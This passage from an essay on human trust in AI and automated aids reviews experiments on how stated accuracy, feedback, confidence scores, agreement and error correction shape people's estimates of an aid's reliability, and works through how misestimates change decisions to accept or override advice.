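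In a related online experiment, 510 people classified 20 emails with a detector that was 60% or 90% reliable. People agreed too often with the 60% detector when its errors were missed phishing emails, and feedback reduced this problem. The experiment did not test rare errors, since even the 90% detector made two errors in 20 emails. A better test, which does not seem to exist yet, would use an aid that is right about 98% of the time, let its errors occur at random, and ask people to estimate its reliability as well as make choices.

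### A stated accuracy and a record of 20 cases

In their 2019 speed-dating experiments, Yin and colleagues told people how accurate an algorithm had been on a large data set, then let them see how it did on 20 new cases.

| Experiment | Participants | Stated accuracy | Accuracy on the first 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% |
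| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% |

The stated accuracy reappeared beside every prediction. Participants received no feedback on individual cases, but after the 20th case a screen showed the algorithm's accuracy so far and their own. They then made 20 more predictions. All the stated figures in the first experiment were true. The researchers had built four algorithms that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 other speed daters, and all four gave the same answers on the 40 cases in the experiment.

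Before the feedback screen, people who had read "90%" or "95%" followed the algorithm more often than people who had read a lower figure or none. Afterwards the stated accuracy still made a difference, but a smaller one. The table gives the share of the variation between participants that it explained in the first experiment:

| Measure | Before the screen | After the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the algorithm's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
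| Agreement with the algorithm | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Trust rating | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These percentages depend on squared differences, so they make the decline look larger than it was. If people within each group varied as much as before, the differences between the groups' averages shrank to 40–47% of their earlier size.

People in all ten groups agreed with the algorithm more often after the screen, whether or not correct predictions earned them a bonus. This is surprising for those who had read "90%" or "95%" and had just learned that the algorithm was right only 80% of the time. The likely reason is that the screen also showed participants their own accuracy, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the algorithm.

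Some people had read that the algorithm was 60% accurate, and had themselves scored above 60% but below the algorithm's actual 80%. After seeing the screen, they switched to its answer more often, by 15 percentage points without a bonus and 11 with one. They seem to have compared themselves with the algorithm's record rather than its stated accuracy. The increase doesn't show how much their estimates of the algorithm rose, because the screen may also have lowered their confidence in themselves.

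The second experiment tested more extreme records. After the algorithm got 20 out of 20 right, people who had read "90%" still followed it more often than people who had read "60%". After it got 11 out of 20 right, the two groups did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, which used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the statement made a difference even after the poor record. Yin and colleagues suspect that the effect of the 30-point difference in the second experiment was too small to detect with that number of participants.

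The algorithm's earlier record had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, everyone saw the same 20 predictions after the screen, and people followed them more often if the algorithm had done well earlier, whatever accuracy they had read. Those 20 predictions were 80% correct, so the earlier record of 55% or 100% was a poor guide to them.

### Effects on belief, trust and behavior

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the procedure with 1,224 people and asked after every case how likely the algorithm was to be right. Their average answer is a much closer measure of perceived reliability than a switch rate. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the algorithm was right on 55% or 95% of the first 20 cases. The algorithm also showed a confidence score with each prediction, always between 50% and 80% for half the groups and between 80% and 100% for the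 others.

Before the feedback screen, the stated accuracy hardly affected people's beliefs. Among those with the less accurate algorithm, people who had read "90%" thought its predictions were only 2.7 percentage points more likely to be right than people who had read "60%" did. The confidence scores made a difference of 7.2 points.

The next table gives each effect as a standardized difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. The "before" column covers the four groups with the less accurate algorithm, and the other columns cover all eight groups.

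| Measure | Stated accuracy, before the screen | Stated accuracy, after | Record, after | Confidence scores, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Agreement | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.35 | No clear effect |
| Switching | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.75 | No clear effect |
| Trust rating | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.77 | No clear effect |

After people saw the record, the stated accuracy had less effect on their trust ratings, as in 2019. Its effect on their beliefs was small from the start and did not shrink. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that experience had almost erased the statement's effect.

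The record changed switching and trust ratings more than beliefs. A 40-point difference in the record moved beliefs by roughly 5 points, judging from the spread of answers before the screen. Participants themselves averaged 53.6% accuracy on the first 20 cases. Learning this would have been a good reason to follow an algorithm that had scored 95%, even for people whose estimate of the algorithm changed little.

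The large effect of the confidence scores on beliefs may be partly an artifact. The algorithm's score and the participant's answer both gave the chance, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the same prediction was right. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people used the score as a starting point for their own answer, which would explain why higher scores raised stated beliefs without reliably changing decisions.

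### Figures that are too high or too low

In experiments by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, people used an aid that was 75% reliable. A false figure of 90% distorted their estimates of its reliability only on the first day, but a false figure of 60% was still keeping estimates too low on the fourth. However, people used the aid in much the same way whatever they had been told, and their use stayed the same or increased with experience.

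The low figure's influence may have lasted longer because people underestimate the reliability they experience. Suppose an aid that is 75% reliable seems 70% reliable to the person watching it. An estimate that starts at 90% will fall past 75%, while one that starts at 60% will stop at 70% and never reach 75%. The high figure would then seem to lose all its influence, even if both figures lost influence at the same speed.

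Errors in remembering or counting can't explain why, in Yin and colleagues' second experiment, the stated accuracy lost its effect after a poor record but not after a perfect one. Participants read the algorithm's exact score, so they didn't need to remember or count. Rechkemmer and Yin also found that a high stated accuracy increased switching and trust mainly when the record was good.

Giving up a stated figure of 90% after seeing 11 correct predictions in 20 is reasonable, since a 90% reliable algorithm would do that badly only about once in 17,000 runs. But a 60% reliable algorithm would get all 20 right only about once in 27,000 runs, so people had at least as much reason to give up the low figure. Suspicion may explain why they gave up the high figure more readily. Users who know that makers have a motive to exaggerate may take a disappointing record as proof of exaggeration and a perfect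 one as luck. Rechkemmer and Yin found this pattern in people's switching and trust ratings but not in their beliefs about the algorithm's accuracy, so the explanation may not apply to estimates.

People may also receive a figure after the experience it describes. In the 2002 experiments with camouflaged soldiers, after students had seen 200 slides, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues told only some of them the total number of errors. All the students then rated the aid's performance and decided whether to rely on it for 10 slides drawn at random from the 200. Those who were told the total rated the aid more favorably, whether it was automated or human.

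A student who had kept an accurate count would have learned nothing from the total. It probably corrected an impression that was too low, which fits the usual finding that people underestimate aids after using them. But a favorable rating isn't a percentage estimate, and some students may have had no clear impression until they heard the number. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* cites earlier work in which uninformed operators developed unrealistic expectations of a system, while operators who knew its reliability trusted it more appropriately. So an accurate figure can give people a better estimate than their own experience does, as well as substitute for that experience.

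### Confidence scores that experience can test

Many aids attach a confidence score to each output. A score of 80% is supposed to mean that the answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a user who gets feedback can check whether about 80% of the answers with that score are right.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when an AI's confidence scores suddenly become misleading. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI to invented questions that nobody could look up. They used the score to judge whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether they had judged correctly. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with scores of 45–85% on right answers and 20–55% on wrong ones. After 10 normal answers, some participants saw a series of wrong answers with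 scores of 70–100%, followed by normal answers until the end.

| Confidently wrong answers | Winnings from the 19th answer on | Average bet on the last 20 answers | Correct judgments of the last 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

One confidently wrong answer had no statistically clear effect on bets, but five such answers lowered bets for the rest of the session. By the last 20 answers, the participants who saw five had relearned how to use the confidence scores and judged the AI almost as well as people who had seen no misleading scores, but they were still reluctant to bet.

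The bets show how sure participants were of their own judgments, not how reliable they thought the AI was, because they could also bet that it was wrong. Caution about money also affects the bets. Someone who is right 90% of the time wins an average of 8 cents per answer by always betting the full 10 cents, yet even the participants who saw no misleading scores bet less than 7 cents.

Slow recovery also doesn't prove that people overweighted the five errors. Consider a learner who simply counts how often answers with scores of 70% or more are right. In normal operation, about 26% of the AI's answers have such scores, and all of those are right. She would have seen about 2.6 of them in the first 10 answers, then five wrong ones in a row:

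| Point in the session | Share of high-scoring answers that were right so far |
|---|---|
| After 10 answers | 100% |
| After 15 answers | 34% |
| After 40 answers | 65% |
| After 60 answers | 74% |

She would still doubt high scores at the end, because the AI had given her so few chances to see them confirmed. A learner who suspected the AI had broken down and then recovered would regain confidence sooner.

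Participants lowered their bets less after seeing right answers with low confidence scores than after seeing wrong answers with high ones. This seems to be another case of errors counting for more than successes, but low scores were also less common. About 17% of normal answers had scores of 40% or less, so participants who distrusted low scores had fewer occasions to reduce a bet. Both kinds of misleading score reduced later winnings by about the same amount. Participants won 4.2 cents per answer after seeing unconfident right answers and 4.0 after seeing confident wrong ones, compared with 5.2 for those who had seen neither.

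When only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions had misleading scores, bets fell on both types, by 0.94 cents on the type with misleading scores and by 0.53 cents on the other.

Misleading scores do less harm if they are wrong in a consistent way, because users can learn to reinterpret them. In *Learning to Trust*, published in March 2026, 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly said which color of moving dot was more common. The colors were in fact equally common, so participants could rely only on the AI's score and on the feedback after each of the 50 cases. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the scores followed different patterns:

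| Scores | Correct judgments, first 10 cases | Correct judgments, last 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Centered on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The paper models how a participant converts the displayed score c into a believed chance v that the AI is right:

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[c/(1 − c)]

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its scores. With b = 0 and w = 1, the participant takes each score at face value. If w is negative, she treats a high score as a sign of error. After each case, feedback changes both numbers in proportion to the difference between the outcome and what she expected.

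When the scores were too high, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and average w rose from about 0.55 to about 2.8. A participant with these values would at first take a score of 60% to mean a 70% chance of being right, but after 50 cases would take it to mean a 32% chance. When the scores were too low, a participant with average values would at first take a score of 40% to mean a 59% chance, and later an 80% chance.

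Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the group that saw them, 44% of participants were right on at most 60% of the last 20 cases, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Among these participants, the average w fell to almost zero, so they had stopped using the scores without discovering that they could read them in reverse.

The experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly, and participants got immediate feedback. They also couldn't form their own opinions about the dots, and such opinions might have distracted them from the scores.

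### How many cases a stated figure is worth

The effects that Rechkemmer and Yin measured allow a rough estimate of how much weight people give a stated accuracy. If it counts as k imagined cases, a stated figure and a record of 20 real cases should influence an estimate in the ratio k to 20. The two stated accuracies were 30 points apart and the two records were 40 points apart, so for beliefs:

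k = 20 × (0.27/30) / (0.45/40) = 16

The same calculation gives about 11 cases for agreement, 7 for switching and between 3 and 4 for trust ratings. These numbers are imprecise. Given the published uncertainty, the number for beliefs could be from about 8 to 31 cases.

Yin and colleagues' first experiment gives a similar estimate through a different calculation. If the stated accuracy and people's earlier assumptions together carry as much weight as K real cases, then seeing 20 real cases should shrink the differences between groups to K/(K + 20) of their original size. The differences shrank to between 40% and 47% of their original size, which implies that K was between 13 and 18.

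About 20 cases therefore seem to be enough to outweigh a stated accuracy, provided that the user knows how many the aid got right. In both experiments, a screen showed participants that number, so their "experience" was really a second description, covering fewer but more familiar cases than the first. Barg-Walkow and Rogers' results suggest that users who have to keep count themselves may need longer.

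People who took the stated accuracy at face value should have given it far more weight, because it came from a large data set. Treating it as 16 cases makes sense only for someone who expects it to be off by about 10 percentage points in her own setting. That much doubt helps her correct a wrong figure, but it also lets chance results in her first few cases pull her away from a correct one. Suppose an aid is 95% reliable, as its maker says. If the figure counts as 16 cases, a user who sees no errors in her first 20 cases will estimate 97.8%, and one who sees two will estimate 92.2%. The second user then expects more than three times as many errors from an identical aid. If both had counted the figure as 500 cases, they would have estimated 95.2% and 94.8%.

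## Estimates formed in everyday use, where answers are seldom checked

In several of the experiments with stated figures, a screen told people how many predictions the algorithm had got right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a pension gets no such tally. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to notice errors. The results of dietary, financial or career advice arrive late and depend on many other things, and some questions about history or relationships never get a settled answer. A decision can also prevent people from seeing the outcome they would need to judge it. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never finds out how she would have done.

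### Which answers people check

Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user learns the truth about only 20 of them. The accuracy she sees depends on how those 20 come to her attention:

| How she learns the truth | Aid right | Aid wrong | Accuracy she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| She checks 20 cases at random | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| She checks the 20 cases where she overrode the aid | 10 | 10 | 50% |
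| 11 errors do visible harm, and she checks 9 other cases at random | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| She checks 20 questions that are easy to look up | 19 | 1 | 95% |

These figures assume that the aid was right in half the cases where she overrode it, and that it does better on questions that are easy to look up. Unchecked answers can also mislead her if she counts them as successes. If she checked 20 of the 100 cases at random and found 4 errors, she would then believe that the aid was right in the other 96.

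More checks of the same kind don't correct the estimate. After 1,000 cases, the user who checks only her overrides will have seen 100 correct outputs and 100 errors. If she treats them as a random sample, she should be 95% sure that the aid's reliability is between 43% and 57%, a range that excludes the true figure.

She would be much less sure if she considered how she had chosen the cases. In the 100-case example, she can conclude from 10 correct outputs and 10 errors only that the aid's accuracy is between 10% and 90%, because the other 80 outputs could all be wrong or all be right. Checking a few of those 80 at random would greatly improve her estimate. If she checks 8 and finds 7 right, her best estimate is (10 + 80 × 7/8)/100, or 80%, although 8 cases still leave a lot of uncertainty.

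Some users stop collecting evidence about an aid because they stop using it. Suppose many people try an 80% reliable aid, check its first five answers, and give up on it if fewer than four are right. About 26% of them will give up, having seen an average accuracy of 55%, and they will see no more answers that could correct their estimate. People who were lucky at the start will keep using the aid and can still discover its errors. Underestimates of an aid's reliability may therefore last longer than overestimates.

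*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites a case reported by Parasuraman and Riley (1997) in which train operators distrusted their automated alarms and disabled them, after which accidents increased. Operators who have switched off an alarm can't learn whether it has improved. But they may have known quite accurately how many alarms were false and still made a bad decision, because a missed hazard does far more harm than a false alarm, so the case doesn't show that they underestimated the alarms' reliability.

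### Agreement with the user's own judgment

People who can't check an answer can still compare it with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for how often two advisers agree on two-choice questions. If the user is right with probability a, the aid is right with probability b, and their errors are unrelated, then:

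agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% reliable aid on 62% of questions and with a 60% reliable aid on 54%. She can therefore tell from agreement which aid is better, but if she treats agreement as reliability, she will underestimate the better aid by 18 points and see a difference of 8 points between the two instead of 20. She can do better by counting only the questions she feels sure about. If she is right on 95% of those, she will agree with the 80% reliable aid on 77% of them.

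Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn how accurate an adviser is without feedback. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers. Half heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the others received no feedback. Both groups valued the accurate advisers more. However, the advisers' errors were unrelated to the volunteers' own. A user who makes exactly the same mistakes as an aid will always agree with it and may think it perfect.

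Lu and Yin varied this overlap while holding accuracy constant. They had 301 people predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, with a model's help and no feedback. For the first 20 cases, they chose ones where at least 80% of people in a pilot study had given the same answer and people had felt confident. The majority answer was right in 14 of the 20. Each of three models was also right in 14, but not always in the same ones:

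| Model | Both right | Both wrong | Only the model right | Only the majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium agreement | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Participants' first answers matched the three models' predictions in 90%, 67% and 45% of cases. The more often a model's predictions had matched their answers, the more accurate participants thought it was, although all three models were right 70% of the time. Participants who had seen more agreement also switched to the model's answer more often in 10 later cases, where the three models made identical predictions. The standardized difference in switching between the high- and low-agreement groups was 0.49. The high-agreement group was also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

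The high-agreement model could not have corrected any of the majority's errors, while the low-agreement model was right in all six cases where the majority was wrong. So people gave the lowest estimates to the model that could have helped them most if they could tell when to follow it.

Telling people the model's accuracy largely removed the effect of earlier agreement on their behavior. In a second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. This figure affected how often they then followed the model, while earlier agreement had no clear overall effect. Among people whose model was 80% accurate, those who had often agreed with it seemed to follow it slightly less, though this could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with a good model began to doubt themselves. Such doubt would be reasonable,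 because someone who agrees with an 80% accurate model on only half of a set of two-choice questions can have answered at most 70% of them correctly.

Agreement may also explain why the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned so little without feedback. In the first four conversations, the assistant agreed with each student's initial answer twice, whether it was always right or always wrong, so the students could not judge its reliability from agreement. They rated an always-right assistant as wrong somewhat less often than the others, but gave the same average rating to one that had been wrong half the time and one that had been wrong every time. In a later experiment that assigned feedback at random, the ratings of students without feedback did not differ significantly between assistants.

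These students did use their own knowledge. The early conversations of that later experiment covered questions they had felt sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting some wrong answers did not make them more resistant to the always-wrong assistant in the last conversation.

Testers at the British consumer organization Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The allowance was actually £20,000, but ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure. A user who believed the higher figure would have shared the error and seen nothing wrong with the answer.

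Some people ask a second AI instead. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people were more likely to agree with a chatbot's correct answers if they knew the topic, trusted chatbots or had confirmation from another AI source. A second AI's confirmation is weaker evidence when both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 68 questions and be right on 94% of those. If they share 15 of their 20 errors, they will agree on 90 questions and be right on only 83% of them.

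In the same study, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot tended to reject its correct answers, so judging difficulty was evidently a poor substitute for checking the answers.

### Long and confident answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from an answer's text whether it is right. Participants read a question with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which users normally don't see.

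The table shows how well each set of probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1.

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | Participants' score | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
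| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.59 | 0.78 |

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so someone who judged a model's usual accuracy correctly would still have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

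In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths and degrees of confidence. They rated answers that began "I am sure" as more likely to be correct than ones that began "I am not sure". They also rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be correct than those with short ones, and answers with no explanation as the least likely. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Length did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers had set it through their instructions to the model.

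Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer. For these responses, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, probably because they knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

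These models are old, but newer work also suggests that a well-argued answer can persuade people whether or not it is right. In Jones and colleagues' 2026 experiment, some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. On the last question, where the assistant was always wrong, it persuaded 42% of the students who talked with it and 17% of those who saw a hint. Yet students rated the conversational assistant as more likely to have made mistakes.

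In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most people said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. Some checked answers with a search engine, and one reported sometimes noticing an error because of "a weird way to say it". Odd wording may reveal some errors, but Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that it is a weak clue on subjects the reader doesn't know.

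People could learn more from a system's refusals. If a chatbot declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, the answers it does give should be more accurate than those of a chatbot that answers everything. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested whether about 600 participants would make this inference. They rated genuine answers as more accurate than invented ones, but their ratings did not depend on how often the system refused.

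### Correcting an aid's mistakes

People who use an aid for writing, coding or labeling often have to fix its errors. To examine how this affects estimates of accuracy, Honeycutt and colleagues had 153 people review 90 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. Participants judged whether the system had handled each image correctly, and everyone saw 18 images with errors. Half the participants also had to correct the boxes, believing that the system would learn from their corrections. Over three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

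After each round, participants estimated how accurate the system had been. Those who made corrections gave lower estimates, whether the system improved, declined or stayed the same. This effect was modest, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in how far estimates were from the system's actual accuracy. Participants who made corrections also trusted the system less.

Both groups had nearly the same evidence, because the researchers excluded anyone who often failed to recognize right or wrong outputs. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the effort of correcting errors made them easier to remember. If approving a correct output takes 5 seconds and repairing a wrong one takes 30, a user of an 80% reliable system would spend 60% of her time on its errors. Participants may also have found the corrections annoying, which could have lowered their trust directly. In either case, a user who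 fixes every error could know how the aid performed on every output and still underestimate its reliability.

### Drivers and their earnings

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash a tool to use in their own work. It recommended working hours and estimated the earnings for each hour by averaging what other drivers in the same city had earned. The researchers asked the drivers to use the tool on seven days within two weeks and answer a short survey after each day.

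These drivers did receive feedback, because they knew what they had earned. They reported that their earnings roughly matched the estimate on 49% of occasions, exceeded it on 23% and fell short on 28%. The estimates therefore seemed about as likely to be too low as too high. But these figures are based on the drivers' impressions, and each driver decided what counted as a match.

Drivers also got no feedback on the hours they did not work, so someone who ignored a recommended evening could not tell whether the estimate for it was right. Their earnings depended on their own choices as well as on demand. Two of the seven drivers interviewed mistakenly thought the tool left out bonuses and tips, so they were comparing their earnings with the wrong figure.

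Some drivers saw a range from a pessimistic to an optimistic estimate. Ten percent of past earnings had fallen below the pessimistic figure. Two drivers judged this figure, which described many drivers, by their own experience and found it implausibly low. One of them lost trust in the tool partly for that reason.

Drivers trusted the tool more when they had earned at least as much as it had estimated. The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale at the start of the trial and almost nothing by the fourth day. This comparison counts an estimate that was too low as a success, so drivers may have been responding to a good day's pay rather than to the estimate's accuracy. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, so disappointed drivers may also have dropped out, leaving a more satisfied group.

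### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys cover many more users but seldom ask for a percentage. In September 2025, Which? surveyed 4,189 British adults and also tested several AI tools on consumer questions. National Technology News' *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’* lists the test scores, which can be set beside the share of each tool's users who said they trusted it "a fair amount" or "a lot":

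| Tool | Test score | Users who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 70–72% |
| Copilot | 68% | 70–72% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 70–72% |
| Meta AI | 55% | 60% |

The two columns measure different things. The test score is an overall mark that reflects qualities such as clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy. The other column shows the share of users who trust the tool a fair amount, which could be 70% whether they thought it was right 65% or 95% of the time. Still, the tool with the lowest score was also the least trusted. Users may have noticed its errors or known its reputation.

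American polls from 2026 suggest more doubt. A Quinnipiac University poll, reported by AI Directory (2026), comes closest to measuring how often people think AI is right. In it, 3% of people said they trusted AI-generated information almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. But someone who believes AI is right nine times in ten might still say she hardly ever trusts it, because she checks everything important.

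Users of health chatbots are also cautious. According to Healthcare Dive, 18% of them told Pew Research Center that the information was very or extremely accurate, while 23% said it was not too accurate or not at all accurate. In a separate June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 46% of people who used chatbots for health found them very or extremely helpful, so many people may value information that they would not call highly accurate. In a Gallup poll that PBS describes, recent users split into thirds that trusted the accuracy of AI health information, distrusted it or did neither.

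None of these polls measured the accuracy of the answers respondents had received, so they can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate it. Respondents do seem more skeptical than the students in the experiments, who, without feedback, usually adopted a chatbot's answer when they were unsure of their own. Respondents answered questions about AI in general, while the students saw a specific answer with an argument for it. A person can doubt chatbots in general and still find a particular answer convincing.

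Frequent users are more positive about AI tools. In the Which? survey, 64% of them trusted AI search tools to a reasonable or great extent, compared with 31% of less frequent users. Pew found a similar pattern, with 45% of heavy AI users rating chatbots' health information as highly accurate. Frequent users may have learned from good experiences, or they may ask questions that suit the tools. People who trusted AI from the start may also use it more, while those who saw early errors may have given up. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

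Even a carefully kept record may be out of date, because developers often replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Suppose a user has checked 50 of an assistant's answers and found 35 right, and an update then raises its reliability from 70% to 90%. If she checks one answer in ten, she will need to ask 200 more questions to check another 20 answers, and another update could arrive in that time. If 18 of those 20 are right and she counts all 70 checks equally, she will estimate 76%. Starting again from a flat prior would give her 86%, but she would do that only if she knew about the update and had reason to think it affected her kind of question.

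## How a wrong estimate changes the decision to accept or override

Suppose a person is choosing between two answers and is 80% sure of hers, but an aid that is 90% reliable recommends the other. For simplicity, assume that either mistake would be equally bad, that she is right 80% of the time when she feels this sure, and that her errors are unrelated to the aid's.

The aid is right and she is wrong in 18% of such cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse is true in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). So when they disagree, the aid is right 69% of the time (0.18/0.26), and she should accept its advice. If she wrongly believes the aid is only 75% reliable, the same calculation gives 43% (0.15/0.35), and she overrides it.

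### When a misestimate reverses the decision

Write r for the aid's actual reliability and c for the person's confidence in her own answer. When they disagree, the probability that the aid is right is:

r(1 − c) / [r(1 − c) + (1 − r)c]

This is more than one half whenever the aid's reliability, r, is greater than her confidence, c, so she should accept the advice in that case. But she doesn't know r, so she has to compare c with her estimate of r, e. She therefore makes the wrong choice only when c lies between e and r. The next table shows this for an aid that is 90% reliable and a user who thinks it is 75% reliable.

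| Her confidence | Chance that the aid is right | Chance by her estimate | What she does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 67% | Accepts | Yes |
| 70% | 79% | 56% | Accepts | Yes |
| 80% | 69% | 43% | Overrides | No |
| 85% | 61% | 35% | Overrides | No |
| 95% | 32% | 14% | Overrides | Yes |

When she is 60% confident, she is 19 points too pessimistic about the advice but still accepts it. At 95%, she would be right to override even if she knew the aid's true reliability.

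Overriding the aid lowers her accuracy by r − c. Across all the cases where she is 80% sure, she would be right 90% of the time if she always took the aid's answer and 80% of the time if she always kept her own, a loss of 10 percentage points. Near the upper end of the range, at a confidence of 89%, the loss is only 1 point.

If her confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the share of cases in the harmful range is 2(r − e) and the average loss in that range is (r − e)/2, so her loss over all cases is (r − e)². Underestimating the aid's reliability by 5 points lowers her accuracy by 0.25 points, by 15 points lowers it by 2.25, and by 30 points lowers it by 9. She would be right 91% of the time with a correct estimate, 88.75% with an estimate of 75%, and 75% without the aid. Small errors in the estimate therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, unless her confidence tends to fall between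 the estimate and the true reliability. Someone who also estimates 75% but is always 80% sure of her own answer would override the aid every time, and be right 80% of the time instead of 90%.

An overestimate can lead a user to accept advice she should override. Suppose the aid is 75% reliable but she believes it is 90% reliable. When she is 80% confident in her own answer and the aid disagrees, she thinks the aid has a 69% chance of being right and accepts its advice, but the true chance is 43%. Across all cases where she is 80% confident, including those where the aid agrees with her, she is then right 75% of the time instead of 80%.

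A user can also misjudge her own accuracy. If she feels 92% sure in cases where she is right only 80% of the time, she will override a 90% reliable aid even though she has estimated its reliability correctly. If she overestimates both herself and the aid, the errors can cancel, and she may still choose correctly between them.

### Alarms and "clear" verdicts

A single reliability figure for the bag-screening aid can lead to a bad decision even if it is accurate. The aid is correct on 90% of all bags, but only 32% of its alarms are correct, compared with 99.4% of its "clear" verdicts. A screener who has no opinion of her own about a bag and applies the 90% figure to both verdicts will put the chance of a weapon at 90% instead of 32% after an alarm, and at 10% instead of 0.6% after a "clear."

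Treating the two errors as equally bad makes little sense here, so suppose that missing a weapon is as bad as 50 needless searches. Opening a bag is then worthwhile if the chance of a weapon is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Her large overestimate of the alarms does no harm, because the true chance of 32% and her estimate of 90% are both above 2%. Her smaller error about the "clear" verdicts does harm, because it would lead her to open all 860 cleared bags. She would make 855 needless searches to find 5 weapons, which justify only 250.

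A screener who has already studied the X-ray needs a different calculation, because her own judgment should already allow for how rare weapons are. Suppose she is 80% sure that a bag is harmless when the alarm sounds. An alarm is nine times as likely for a bag with a weapon as for one without, so the odds of a weapon rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. If she instead combined her judgment with the alarm's predictive value of 32%, she would count the rarity of weapons twice and arrive at 11%.

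The 90% figure gives the correct answer in that case only because the aid does equally well on bags with and without weapons. The explosives detector that Huegli and colleagues described to screeners had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of a bomb by almost 11, while a "clear" divides them by less than 4. If 5% of bags held a bomb, its overall accuracy would be 92%. A screener who is 80% sure she sees a bomb, and then gets a "clear," should still put the chance of a bomb at 52%. If she treated the "clear" as 92% reliable, she would put the chance at 26%.

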